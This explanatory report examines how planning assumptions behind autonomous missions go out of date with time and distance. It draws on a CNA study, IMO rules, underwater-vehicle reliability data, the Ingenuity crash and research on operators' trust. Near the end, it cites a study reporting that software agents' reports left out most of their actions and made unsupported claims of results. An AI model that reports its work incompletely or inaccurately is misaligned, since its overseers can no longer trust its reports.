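# Misplaced confidence in autonomous systems on long or distant missions, and the requirement to disable autonomy in the field

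## Where the requirement comes from and what it asks

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Examples include uncrewed ships and aircraft, underwater survey vehicles, planetary rovers, self-driving cars, and software that decides on loan applications. People use such systems for work that is tedious or dangerous, requires faster reactions than a person's, or is too far away for anyone to steer each movement.

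Before an autonomous system leaves, somebody has to judge that the risk of sending it is acceptable. That judgement depends on planning assumptions about the weather, the amount of traffic, whether the radio link will hold and who will be present. These conditions rarely have time to change on a short trip close to home, but they can change during a mission that lasts several weeks or crosses a thousand kilometres. If the operators keep relying on the original judgement after conditions change, their belief that the system still acts at acceptable risk is misplaced confidence. One proposed remedy is to equip the system with a way to disable some or all of its autonomous functions in the field.

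### Degrees of autonomy

The degree of autonomy is how much of a task the system does without a human, from none of it to all of it. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats it as a gradual property. It can change during a mission and differ between parts of one machine. For example, a ship might steer itself while a person ashore operates its cameras.

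Huang and colleagues also warn against measuring autonomy only by the absence of people. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous. Their framework therefore scores a system on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from humans. Environment matters most for long missions, because it can become more difficult while the system stays the same. They postulate, but do not test, that risk rises with the gap between the capability a mission demands and the capability the system has. If they are right, a storm or a fleet of fishing boats raises the risk of a patrol even when the software is unchanged.

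Current maritime rules include conditions in the definition of autonomy. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code is voluntary from 1 July 2026, and a binding version should enter into force in 2032. In the code, which appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), "autonomous" describes only processes or equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". Each ship needs an operating envelope, which describes what it can do and within what limits, and at least one fallback state, a predefined condition it enters when it can no longer stay inside the envelope.

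The code also requires the affected part of the risk assessment to be redone if a change in the initial assumptions, systems or equipment alters the ship's documented concept of operations. Its example is a remote control centre that has approval to run one ship and then takes on a second. Managers make that kind of change deliberately, but a change in traffic 1,500 kilometres from shore may go unnoticed, in which case nobody would redo the assessment.

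### An example: the patrol vessel

Suppose a navy sends an unarmed, uncrewed surface vessel on a 30-day patrol, 1,500 kilometres from the operators who supervise it by satellite. Its four autonomous functions are keeping to a route, avoiding collisions, selecting which passing ships to approach for a closer look, and transmitting reports. The planners judged the risk acceptable based on ten assumptions.

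| Assumption | What the planners take as true at departure |
|---|---|
| Weather | Waves stay below 3 metres |
| Traffic | Few ships cross the area, and they keep to known routes |
| People | No small fishing boats work in the area, and nobody there needs rescue |
| Communications | The satellite link never drops for more than an hour |
| Positioning | Satellite positioning is accurate to within 10 metres |
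| Boundaries | The charts are current, and the vessel may lawfully enter every part of the area |
| Sensors | Radar and cameras perform as they did in testing |
| Machinery | Engine and steering work, and the fuel lasts 30 days with a reserve |
| Operators | A trained operator ashore watches this vessel and no other |
| Interference | Nobody jams, hacks, boards or tries to seize the vessel |

The vessel and its figures are hypothetical, but the headings follow real guidance. Under IMO's code, an operating envelope should cover the area, its connectivity and traffic, the environmental limits, and the division of tasks between people and machines. Huang and colleagues list sea state, positioning aids, electromagnetic interference, and the size, density and intent of surrounding objects among the factors that make an environment complex. IMO's code would not bind this vessel because it exempts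 warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service.

### The CNA study

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) describes both the problem and a proposed remedy for naval systems. The three worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre, and two Navy offices sponsored them. CNA released the 114-page study to the public on 30 December 2021 (CNA, 2021).

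The US Department of Defense already had a review process for autonomous weapons and a set of ethical principles for artificial intelligence, but both rely on words such as "appropriate", which engineers cannot measure. Stumborg and colleagues wanted to identify what people must consider before they transfer a decision to a machine, and to turn it into a checklist of items that a contractor could test and a commander could tick off.

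They could have asked a panel of experts, and their sponsor had in fact supplied a first list from one. They chose instead to collect concerns from the written record. The team read almost 200 documents, among them military targeting doctrine, national strategies for artificial intelligence, papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and the publications of groups that want autonomous weapons banned. This yielded 4,641 separate concerns, which went into a spreadsheet. The team then removed duplicates, along with concerns that autonomy does not introduce, concerns that are neither legal nor ethical, and concerns that nobody could measure or act on. They split some compound entries in two and wrote each survivor as a question. That left 565 questions, which they sorted by affinity into 13 groups, the "dimensions" of the title:

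1. Standard semantics and concepts: do all parties use the same terms in the same sense?
2. Continuity of legal accountability: does a human answer for the system at every moment?
3. Degree of autonomy: can people adjust it as circumstances change?
4. Necessity of autonomy: does it bring an advantage that justifies its risk?
5. Command and control: can the commander keep control, and does the system fail safely, for instance by loitering or returning to base, if control is lost?
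6. Protected persons and objects: will anyone or anything be present that the law shields from force?
7. Pre-operational audit logs: do records trace the data, software and hardware that went into the system?
8. Operational audit logs: do records allow investigators to reconstruct a mission?
9. Human-machine teaming: does the division of work draw on human judgement?
10. Test and evaluation adequacy: did the tests resemble the real environment?
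11. Training and education: do developers, commanders and operators know the system's limits?
12. Mission duration and geographic extent: will the planning assumptions last as long and reach as far as the mission?
13. Civil and natural rights: have developers looked for bias that could harm people unfairly?

Department of Defense specialists then commented on the draft. Some objected to questions that conflicted with their organisation's position, but the authors kept them because they wanted the list to include the concerns of people who disagree with one another.

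The method gave the list its breadth and also its main weakness, which is that it records what informed people worry about and contains no accident rates. The authors declined to rank the questions, arguing that a question's importance varies with the operation and that how often it appears in the literature is a poor guide to its importance. For example, only two of their documents mentioned whether a machine can recognise an act of surrender. The inclusion of a question among the 565 is therefore not evidence that the failure it concerns is common.

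### The twelfth dimension

The leading question of the twelfth dimension is whether a mission will last so long, or range so widely, that the conditions behind the risk assessment change enough to increase risk. According to the study, conditions on a long mission may change with time and distance until they differ from those for which the designers built the system. By the time the system has to do its task, the risk assessment and the preprogrammed plan may both be invalid. Thinking about performance across time and space is therefore crucial to preventing misplaced confidence, which the study calls "misconstrued confidence". The system should also be able to operate effectively as conditions change and "be equipped to disable autonomous functionalities".

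Stumborg and colleagues cite no incident or experiment at this point, and they do not say whose confidence they mean, though commanders and operators are the obvious candidates. The detail is in 19 questions, in three groups. Five concern dividing the mission in time:

1. Can the commander shorten the mission so that the planning assumptions hold from start to finish?
2. Does an operator's choice of target expire at a set time during the mission, with an alert to select and verify targets again?
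3. Can the commander set one degree of autonomy for loitering and another for active work?
4. Are the communication links reliable enough for the length and reach of the mission?
5. Just before acting, can the system compare the assumptions it received at the start with what its sensors now measure, and abort if they differ?

Shortening the mission needs no new technology, but a distant vessel would then spend a larger share of its time in transit. At 10 knots, the patrol vessel needs about three and a half days to cover 1,500 kilometres, so a three-day patrol would require almost seven days of travel. A navy that wants a month of coverage therefore has good reason to keep the vessel on station and look for a remedy on board.

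Seven questions concern dividing the mission in space:

6. Can the commander shrink the area to one in which the planning assumptions are uniform?
7. Can the commander split a large area into smaller uniform ones, and send to each a separate system programmed for local conditions?
8. Does the system adjust its approved degree of autonomy and its permitted actions to its location?
9. If a target leaves the area in which the operator verified it, can the system still engage it, or does it stop at once?
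10. Does the system adjust its degree of autonomy and permitted actions to its distance from a human operator?
11. Can the system detect that its assigned area is too large for reliable autonomous operation?
12. Can the system detect that basic conditions differ from one part of its area to another?

These vary widely in difficulty. A commander can draw a smaller box on a chart in a minute, but a vessel needs some model of its own reliability to tell when its area is too large, and the study does not describe how to build one. The question about a target that leaves its area has no yes-or-no answer, so it cannot go on a checklist until someone decides which of the two behaviours is right.

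The last seven concern what the study calls preprogrammed disablement:

13. Does a switch disable the autonomous functions after a set time?
14. Does a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates, disable them if the system strays from its authorised area?
15. If risk falls as the mission grows longer or wider, can the operator increase the system's autonomy?
16. Does the commander find out when a higher authority has overridden the disablement switch?
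17. Can the switch disable certain functions or subsystems and leave the others running?
18. Is there a "soft" switch, one that preset conditions or an authorised override can reverse?
19. Once disabled, can the system return safely and securely to a set location?

Two of the 19 deal with targets and don't apply to an unarmed vessel. The other 17 apply, but the only triggers in the disablement group are a timer and a boundary, and neither detects a failed planning assumption. If a fishing fleet moves into the patrol area on day 9, the assumption about people becomes false, but the vessel is still inside its geofence and a timer set for day 30 won't go off for another three weeks. The fifth question does compare assumptions with measurements, but its remedy is to abort a single action, which leaves the autonomous functions on.

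### The third dimension

The third dimension is whether people can adjust the degree of autonomy to match different or changing tolerance for risk. Stumborg and colleagues reason that more autonomy can raise the chance of an unintended harmful result, and that the risk a commander will accept varies by person and situation. People should therefore reduce autonomy when tolerance is low and may increase it when tolerance is high. Stumborg and colleagues prefer "degree" to "level" because levels suggest fixed bands, while autonomy varies continuously.

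Several of the dimension's 15 questions apply directly to the fishing fleet. One is whether the degree of autonomy can change according to preset rules, or in response to new information that the rules don't cover. Others are whether it can drop when the environment, an enemy or a malfunction puts the system in more danger, whether each function can be adjusted separately, and whether the system can run at the lowest degree that will still accomplish the mission. With such controls, the function that selects ships to approach could shut off when small boats arrive, while collision avoidance stays on.

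The study contains no formula, but one inequality shows how the two dimensions fit together. Let R(a, c) be the risk of running the system at degree of autonomy a under conditions c, and let T be the most risk the commander will accept. The mission is acceptable while

R(a, c) ≤ T.

The twelfth dimension covers changes in c, and the third covers changes in T. In both cases, a is the quantity people can still alter once the vessel is far away. A plain on-off switch allows only two values of a, so the commander must choose between running on assumptions that have failed and giving up most of the mission. An adjustable system also allows values in between.

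Lowering a does not always lower R. A vessel under way in traffic is more dangerous with its collision avoidance off, and Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of autonomy does not always add risk. When the machine gives up a function, someone must take it over or it stops. The third dimension therefore includes whether a human operator is equipped and prepared to take over mid-operation. For the patrol vessel, that depends on two more of its ten assumptions, communications and operators, and either may also have failed.

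### From a question to a contract

The study presents its questions as considerations, some of which may become requirements, so it does not oblige every autonomous system to carry a disablement switch. One example it gives is whether a system can report malfunctions to its operator. If the commander concludes that nothing could interrupt communications, the answer is yes and there is nothing to mitigate. If an interruption is possible, the commander must reduce the risk or accept it. Money and time are limited, so commanders will accept some risks. A few questions also make no sense for certain machines; a disposable drone, for example, can hardly preserve a log of its mission. A commander could read all 17 applicable questions, answer no to most of them, and still send the vessel out in conformity with the study, because it requires only that the choice be informed.

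A question about a system becomes binding when a buyer writes it into a contract as a "shall statement". In the study's example, the question is whether a system can recognise symbols such as a Red Cross or Red Crescent, which mark people and objects protected from force, and the requirement is that the system shall recognise them. A supplier that fails to meet such a requirement generally does not get paid. Program managers sort these statements into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" requirements, which are desirable if resources allow. Any risk the program managers leave untreated passes to the commander who receives the system. Stumborg and colleagues recommend going further and making the presence of such safeguards a mandatory performance parameter for every autonomous system the department buys.

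For the patrol vessel, the question about a timer becomes the requirement "The vessel shall disable its autonomous functions after a set time." Nobody can test this until the buyer specifies which functions, how long, counting from when, what the vessel does next and who may reverse it. A usable version might read, "The vessel shall disable autonomous selection of ships to approach 72 hours after an operator last confirmed the planning assumptions, shall then hold position, and shall restore the function only on an authenticated command." An inspector can check that in harbour with a clock. The buyer might make it a threshold requirement and leave the harder comparison of assumptions with sensor readings as an objective. The right time limit depends on how quickly a particular mission's assumptions go out of date, and the study gives no method for choosing it.

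## How a risk assessment goes out of date with time and distance

A buyer has to know how quickly the planning assumptions go out of date before setting a time limit on a system's autonomy. An assumption may hold for years or only for an afternoon, depending on what can make it false. The patrol vessel's ten assumptions can fail through gradual change, sudden events, wear on the vessel, entry into a different area, or an adversary's deliberate acts.

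### How planning assumptions fail

Gradual drift is difficult to notice because no day looks very different from the one before. Over a month at sea, the season changes, average wave height rises, and fishing boats follow the fish into new waters. Planners who work from averages can miss these changes. *Long-Range Route-planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Polar Oceans* (2021) describes a way to measure how much they miss. The researchers computed the best routes for each month from monthly ice data, then simulated journeys against daily ice records, which could come from a different year. Their slower vehicle travels at 1 kilometre per hour and would need 62 days to cover 1,500 kilometres, so ice can close a route that was open at departure.

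A sudden event changes conditions within hours and often makes several assumptions false at once. If a ferry sinks in the patrol area, there are people in the water, and the ships that come to rescue them do not keep to known routes. Nobody can forecast a sinking, though forecasts may give a few days' warning of a storm.

Wear changes the system even when its surroundings stay as planned. Salt clouds the camera lenses, and weed on the hull increases fuel consumption. Repairs and upgrades also change the system, because a new component makes the vessel slightly different from the one the testers examined.

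A risk assessment goes out of date when a system enters a different area, just as it does when time passes. A vessel may be in perfect order on a calm day, but 50 kilometres further on, the charts are older and another state claims the water. The vessel can end up there because a current pushed it off course or a commander extended the mission.

An adversary chooses which of the risk assessment's assumptions to attack and when. A 30-day patrol gives a hostile navy time to learn the vessel's habits, and the navy will prefer attacks that the operators cannot see, such as a false positioning signal that still looks accurate. Past frequencies are a poor guide to this kind of failure, so a year without jamming is weak evidence that nobody will jam the vessel next week.

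### The arithmetic of ten assumptions

Suppose that each of the patrol vessel's ten assumptions has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, that the failures are independent, and that a failed assumption stays failed. One assumption survives a day with probability 0.99, and all ten survive t days with probability

P(t) = 0.99^(10t).

The chance that all ten assumptions still hold is about 90% after 1 day, 50% after 7 days and 5% after 30. Each assumption has a 74% chance of lasting 30 days, but the risk assessment depends on all ten. On average, the first assumption fails after about ten days, and two or three are false by day 30.

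The 1% is hypothetical, and each real assumption would have its own rate. The number of assumptions matters as much as the rate. If a plan depends on five assumptions instead of ten, the chance that all of them hold for the month is 22%, so planners can keep an assessment valid for longer by relying on fewer assumptions.

The least realistic part of the model is that assumptions fail independently. A storm can raise the waves, cut the satellite link and blind the cameras within the same hour. The table shows the chance that all ten assumptions still hold under different patterns of failure. In every column, each assumption starts with a 1% daily risk of failing.

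| Day | Independent failures | Half of each assumption's risk comes from one shared cause | All of the risk comes from one shared cause | Independent failures, with the daily risk doubling after day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| 7 | 49% | 68% | 93% | 49% |
| 14 | 24% | 46% | 87% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 19% | 74% | 0.5% |

When the assumptions behind a risk assessment tend to fail together, the chance that all of them still hold is higher, because the failures are concentrated in fewer missions, but those missions go worse. If the assumptions about weather and communications fail independently, the chance that both have failed by day 30 is about 7%. If they share a single cause, the chance is 26%, and the operators lose the communications link in the same storm that makes them need it.

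Wear, or an adversary who is still learning, would make the failure rate rise over time. The rate can also fall if most defects show up early and the systems that get past the first days are the sound ones. A designer who wants to base a timer setting on how the rate changes needs measured rates to tell which of these applies.

P(t) is the probability that the reasons for accepting the risk are all still true, not the probability of a safe mission. Waves of 3.1 metres make the weather assumption false, but they do not endanger a vessel that can handle 5 metres, and the sea may be calm again the next day.

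### How old information loses its value

A report of another ship's position goes out of date much faster than the assumptions in the model. If the ship can travel at v knots and nobody has seen it for t hours, it may be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)².

A ship last seen 6 hours ago that can make 10 knots may be up to 60 nautical miles from that position in any direction. The circle it could be in covers about 11,300 square nautical miles, slightly less than the area of Switzerland. The area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so it was only 314 square nautical miles after 1 hour and will be about 45,000 after 12 hours. A radar with a range of 12 nautical miles would cover 4% of the six-hour circle.

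The circle is a worst case. A cargo ship on a regular route is probably close to where its last course and speed would put it. A smuggler trying to avoid the patrol may be anywhere in the circle, and smugglers are the ones the operators most want to find.

*Probabilistic Method for Optimizing Submarine Search and Rescue Strategy Under Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar loss of value in a simulated search for a disabled submersible. The chance of finding it was greatest about 2 hours after the failure and much lower after 8. Adding sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, raised the chance of success from 2.87% to 24.00%, but the last increase added only another 0.69 percentage points. More sensors can only partly make up for old information.

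### Underwater vehicles: survival against distance

Underwater vehicles provide some of the best statistics on how risk accumulates over a mission. A vehicle that develops a fault in open water usually floats up and its crew collects it, but a vehicle under ice cannot surface, so researchers have had to estimate the chance of losing it for each kilometre it travels there.

Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, analysed 240 missions that a British research vehicle made between 1996 and 2000. Autosub travelled 2,994 kilometres in that time, and its logs contained 64 faults. Human error was the most common cause, and few faults had anything to do with the vehicle's autonomy. The team fitted a Weibull distribution, a survival curve whose failure rate can rise or fall with distance:

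R(x) = exp(−(x/α)^β).

Here R(x) is the chance of travelling x kilometres without a fault, and α is the distance by which 63% of missions would have had a fault. The failure rate is constant if β equals 1, as in the ten-assumption model. It falls with distance if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1.

For all faults together, β was 0.678, so the vehicle was most likely to develop a fault early in a mission. Griffiths and colleagues also identified seven missions that would have ended in loss if ice had covered the sea. For these, β was 1.208, which means that the danger increased with distance. The increase was due to two missions in which Autosub hit the seabed while following its shape in the Strait of Sicily. On the second, it became stuck under an overhanging cliff until a remotely operated vehicle recovered it. Without those two missions, β was 1.0065, so the danger was almost constant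 with distance.

The simple model's constant rate therefore describes Autosub fairly well in mid-water but poorly near the bottom. The fitted curves give the vehicle an 85% chance of surviving 100 kilometres under ice in mid-water, but 76% when the two seabed collisions are included. Seven events are too few to support much more than these estimates. When extended to 300 kilometres, the curves make a loss more likely than a fault of any kind, which is impossible.

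The same logs show that an old estimate can be too low once the system has changed. During the science campaigns of 1999, Autosub had 5 faults in 1,034 kilometres. At that rate, there would have been about 4 faults in the 869 kilometres of the following year's missions, but there were 14. The team had introduced a new recovery float, which caused several problems, and the emergency system had dropped its weights several times for no reason.

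In early 2001 the team took Autosub to the Weddell Sea in Antarctica, where it travelled 275 kilometres under ice over ten missions. They used the mid-water curve to predict a 0.636 chance that it would survive the campaign. It did, although it hit the side of an iceberg at a depth of 150 metres. One survival neither confirms nor refutes that prediction. Its successor, Autosub2, did not come back from its third Antarctic mission, in February 2005. According to *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025), heavy ice kept the support ship from retrieving it, and it stayed trapped until its batteries ran out.

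Because losses are so rare, later work relied more on expert judgement. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, gave eight specialists a list of 63 faults and incidents from the life of the next vehicle, Autosub3. The specialists estimated the probability that each would lead to loss. The team then combined the estimates with the distances at which the faults had occurred:

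S(r) = ∏ (1 − pᵢ/nᵢ), over all faults that occurred before distance r.

Here pᵢ is the probability that fault i leads to loss, and nᵢ is the number of missions that reached the point where it appeared. If one of 20 missions that reach 30 kilometres develops a fault there, and the experts give that fault a 10% chance of causing a loss, the survival estimate is multiplied by 1 − 0.1/20, or 0.995. Brito and colleagues used the method to estimate Autosub3's chances under Pine Island Glacier in early 2009.

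An expert's estimate also depends on planning assumptions. For missions under sea ice, the experts had assumed ice up to 2 metres thick covering half the sea, and a support ship able to break it. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes a probability network that revises their estimates for different ice conditions or a different ship. In a test using measurements from the Amundsen Sea, where the ice cover was complete and mostly 2 metres thick, the most likely range for the chance of loss after a fault stayed at 1–3%, but the 95th percentile rose from the 3–10% range to the 20–30% range.

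The revision can also lower the estimated risk. Off Greenland in August 2004, the ice was mostly sparse, and the network gave a lower risk than in the reference case even though the support ship was less capable. The researchers checked that the network behaves sensibly, for instance that thicker ice never lowers the risk, but they did not test its predictions against actual losses.

One comparison of forecasts with results exists, but it is weak. In *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments*, Brito and Chang (2018) looked at Nereid-UI, a vehicle for work under ice. Before its first mission, five experts judged 113 ways it could fail. The optimists' answers implied an 18% chance of losing the vehicle in five hours under ice, and the pessimists' answers implied 45%. Its team then launched and recovered it successfully on 15 of 16 missions. The chance of that many successes would be about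 one in five if the optimists were right and about one in a thousand if the pessimists were.

Brito and Chang nevertheless conclude that the pessimists did better, but this does not follow from their data, because they entered 6 successes into their statistical test instead of 15. The data cannot show that the optimists were right either, since more than half of the missions lasted about two hours or less and several only rehearsed launch and recovery.

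Gliders, which move slowly through the sea by changing their buoyancy, run much longer missions. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, by Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, estimates that a deep-water glider has about a 0.5 chance of completing a 90-day mission. If the failure rate is constant, that is a 0.8% chance of failure per day, which is close to the hypothetical 1% in the ten-assumption model and covers only the vehicle. The data came from European users, many with early commercial gliders, so newer ones may be more reliable.

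Most of these estimates leave out the people ashore or on the support ship. *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2020) criticises existing methods for focusing on the vehicle's technology, and argues that organisational, human and external factors also affect the risk of loss in the Antarctic. A change of crew can therefore make an estimate out of date even if the vehicle and the ice stay the same.

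The loss of the Swedish vehicle Ran shows that a vehicle with a good record can still fail to return. In 2022 it spent 27 days under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica and, according to the University of Gothenburg, travelled more than 1,000 kilometres. It returned in January 2024 and made several successful dives under the nearby Thwaites Glacier. It then failed to reach its meeting point on the expedition's last planned dive, which was under Dotson according to ITGC, the international research programme on Thwaites. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that a search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing, so the cause remains unknown.

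Project leader Anna Wåhlin told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that experience from over 40 missions under ice "gave us confidence". Forty missions without a loss are good evidence that the risk per mission is below about 7%, but not that it is much lower. At 7% per mission, a team has roughly even odds of losing its vehicle within the next ten missions. These figures hold only if the next missions resemble the earlier ones.

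### Ingenuity: a change of terrain

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter operated on Mars for almost three years longer than planned before it crashed. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, as *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) notes, so nobody could steer it during a flight. The helicopter estimated its position by dead reckoning, which means adding up its measured movements from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate in this method, so the helicopter corrected them using a downward-facing camera. NASA explains that the software predicted where features from earlier images should appear in a new image, then used the difference between their predicted and actual places to correct its estimates of position and speed.

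The navigation method depends on visible surface features. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the Ingenuity helicopter, reports in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that engineers designed the navigation for flat, pebbly ground and planned up to five test flights in 30 days. Ingenuity made 72 flights and covered more than 30 times the planned distance, eventually reaching a region of steep, almost featureless sand ripples. In May 2021, after the sixth flight, NASA had listed sand ripples among the features the software could recognise.

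The trouble developed over three flights. Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of featureless sand the helicopter had yet flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Chief engineer Travis Brown said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation was "starting to struggle", but it had done as badly before. On Flight 71 it failed badly enough to cause an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, but seemed undamaged.

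Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to let the controllers locate the helicopter. It climbed to 12 metres and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. The investigators think it hit the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed and tipped over so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

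JPL calls this the most likely of several possible scenarios. The investigators had no flight recorder and little telemetry, and SpaceNews reports that they could not rule out fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 as the cause of the blades breaking. They were more certain about the navigation, since data sent during the flight showed it losing track of the ground.

Ingenuity's crash had little to do with time. The assumption about terrain was as good on day 900 as on day 1 while the helicopter stayed over pebbles, and it could have failed on the sixth flight if the team had sent the helicopter over the dunes. The team also knew they were far outside the original plan. A rule grounding Ingenuity once the planned conditions no longer applied would have prevented the crash, but also most of the 67 extra flights. Operating a machine beyond its risk assessment can be sensible when no people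 are nearby, provided that somebody makes the choice knowingly and revises the estimate of risk.

Engineers can also remove an assumption, such as that the ground is flat. The visual navigation used in the Mars 2020 mission, which carried Ingenuity, needed flat ground. A proposed successor to Ingenuity would explore cliffs and craters, and *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a navigation method for it that works without flat ground. In Valles Marineris, a Martian canyon system, the ground can rise or fall by 8,000 metres over a short distance.

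### Shorter periods and smaller areas

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a commander can shorten a mission, or split its area, so that the planning assumptions hold throughout. Splitting 30 days into ten three-day periods does not by itself make failure less likely. In the ten-assumption model, each period has a 74% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that all ten do is still 5%.

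The benefit comes from checking the assumptions between periods and changing the plan if one has failed. Without any checks, the patrol vessel would end about 21 of its 30 days with at least one false assumption. A complete check every three days would reduce that to about 5 days, and a daily check to about 3. This works only if the checks find what has gone wrong. An operator who confirms the vessel's position by reading it from the vessel's own receiver will not discover that someone is sending the receiver false signals.

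Shorter periods can increase risk if each one begins with a new launch. On the Autosub curve for all faults, a single 150-kilometre mission has a 40% chance of a fault, while fifteen 10-kilometre missions have a 71% chance of at least one in total. Many of the extra faults would occur near the ship, where they do less harm. Griffiths and colleagues therefore suggested staying with the vehicle for the first part of a long mission. If the first 10 kilometres of 150 pass without a fault, the risk for the remainder is 35% instead of 40%. The Autosub3 team monitored the start of its missions this way at Pine Island Glacier in 2009, and *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* calls the strategy effective. The patrol vessel can have its assumptions checked at sea over the satellite link, so it gets most of the benefit of shorter periods without the extra launches.

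Assessing smaller areas separately helps when the risk varies widely across the whole area. Suppose the risk of a collision averages 2% per patrol, but is 0.5% in three quarters of the area and 6.5% in the quarter nearest the fishing grounds. If the planners treat that quarter separately, they can keep the vessel out of it or have an operator take over there. Autosub's record suggests that missions close to the seabed should also be treated separately.

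Dividing the area does not protect against a failure that affects all of it, such as a satellite outage. It also works only if the boundaries stay where the planners drew them. The edge of the sea ice and fishing fleets both move, so fixed boundaries become an eleventh assumption, with its own chance of failing each day.

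## Why operators stay confident after conditions change

When a fishing fleet moves into the patrol area, the risk assessment is out of date even if no one ashore knows. Operators may understandably keep relying on the assessment because the vessel has worked well so far and its reports look the same as they did yesterday.

### Trust calibration and its two failures

Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a system matches its reliability in current conditions. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) shaped most later work on it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

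Calibration can fail when operators rely on a system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes misuse as occurring when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation where it is ill suited. Operators who do not know about the fishing fleet are in that position. Disuse means rejecting a system that would have done the job, which wastes money and effort.

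Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, express calibration as a gap:

Δ = H − M.

H is how much a person trusts the system and M is how trustworthy the system is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between them is Δ = H − M. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is above a chosen threshold τ and under-trusts it if Δ is below −τ. Suppose H and M are both 0.9 for the patrol vessel's choice of ships to approach. If the fleet's arrival lowers M to 0.5, Δ rises from 0 to 0.4, and the operators now over-trust the vessel even though their trust in it has not changed.

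A small gap between an operator's trust and a system's trustworthiness can also be luck. An operator who would trust any vessel has the right level of trust in a reliable one, but only until it becomes less reliable. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) therefore describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by changing how trustworthy a system is and measuring whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly.

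Complacency and automation bias are related forms of over-reliance. Complacency is a drop in how closely people monitor a system that usually works. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. One of its examples is the UK Post Office, where managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people who ran local branches were thieves than that the accounting software was wrong. The software was faulty, and 736 people were wrongfully prosecuted as a result.

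### How confidence outlasts its grounds

Confidence often begins with good evidence. Suppose an operator starts out believing that the patrol vessel picks the right ships 80% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten observed choices. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard rule for how such a belief should change with experience:

p = (S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

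Here p₀ is the initial belief, S is its weight, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong choices since then. If the vessel gets 95 of its first 100 choices right, the operator should expect it to be right about 94% of the time. Then the fishing boats arrive, and it gets only one choice in five right. After ten of these choices the rule still gives 88%, and it takes 160 of them to bring the belief down to 50%. After a good record of only 20 choices, 19 of them right, it would have taken 40.

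The rule responds slowly because it gives an old success as much weight as a new failure, as if reliability never changed. After a long run of successes, even an operator who reasons correctly can therefore be slow to lose confidence. Giving recent choices more weight would speed up the response but make the operator overreact to a few unlucky mistakes.

Success also makes people watch less closely. Tesla's then president tested Autopilot in the weeks before the system's first fatal US crash, in 2016. Kahn and colleagues recount that he praised its performance in an email and admitted he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

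People also carry trust from one setting to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of drivers who first used a more capable automated system and then brought that baseline of trust to other, possibly less capable ones. The patrol vessel's operators could make the same mistake without changing machines if they based their trust in the vessel on trials in a quiet stretch of sea.

Distance leaves operators with less evidence that could correct misplaced confidence. Operators ashore lose "ship sense", which includes the motion of the deck and the view outside, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). They depend on what the vessel transmits, and it sends its reports autonomously.

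A system's own reports can leave out most of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that software agents' reports mostly described outcomes and mentioned about 9% of the actions the agents had carried out. Of the unsupported claims the researchers checked by hand, most gave a result without the action that would have produced it. A patrol report that reads "sector searched, nothing found" would have the same defect if it omitted that the radar was off for half the search.

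When a system raises no alarm, people tend to assume it is working. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Of the participants, 67% noticed the false alarm and 34% noticed the miss. Trust fell among people who detected the failures but rose among those who did not.

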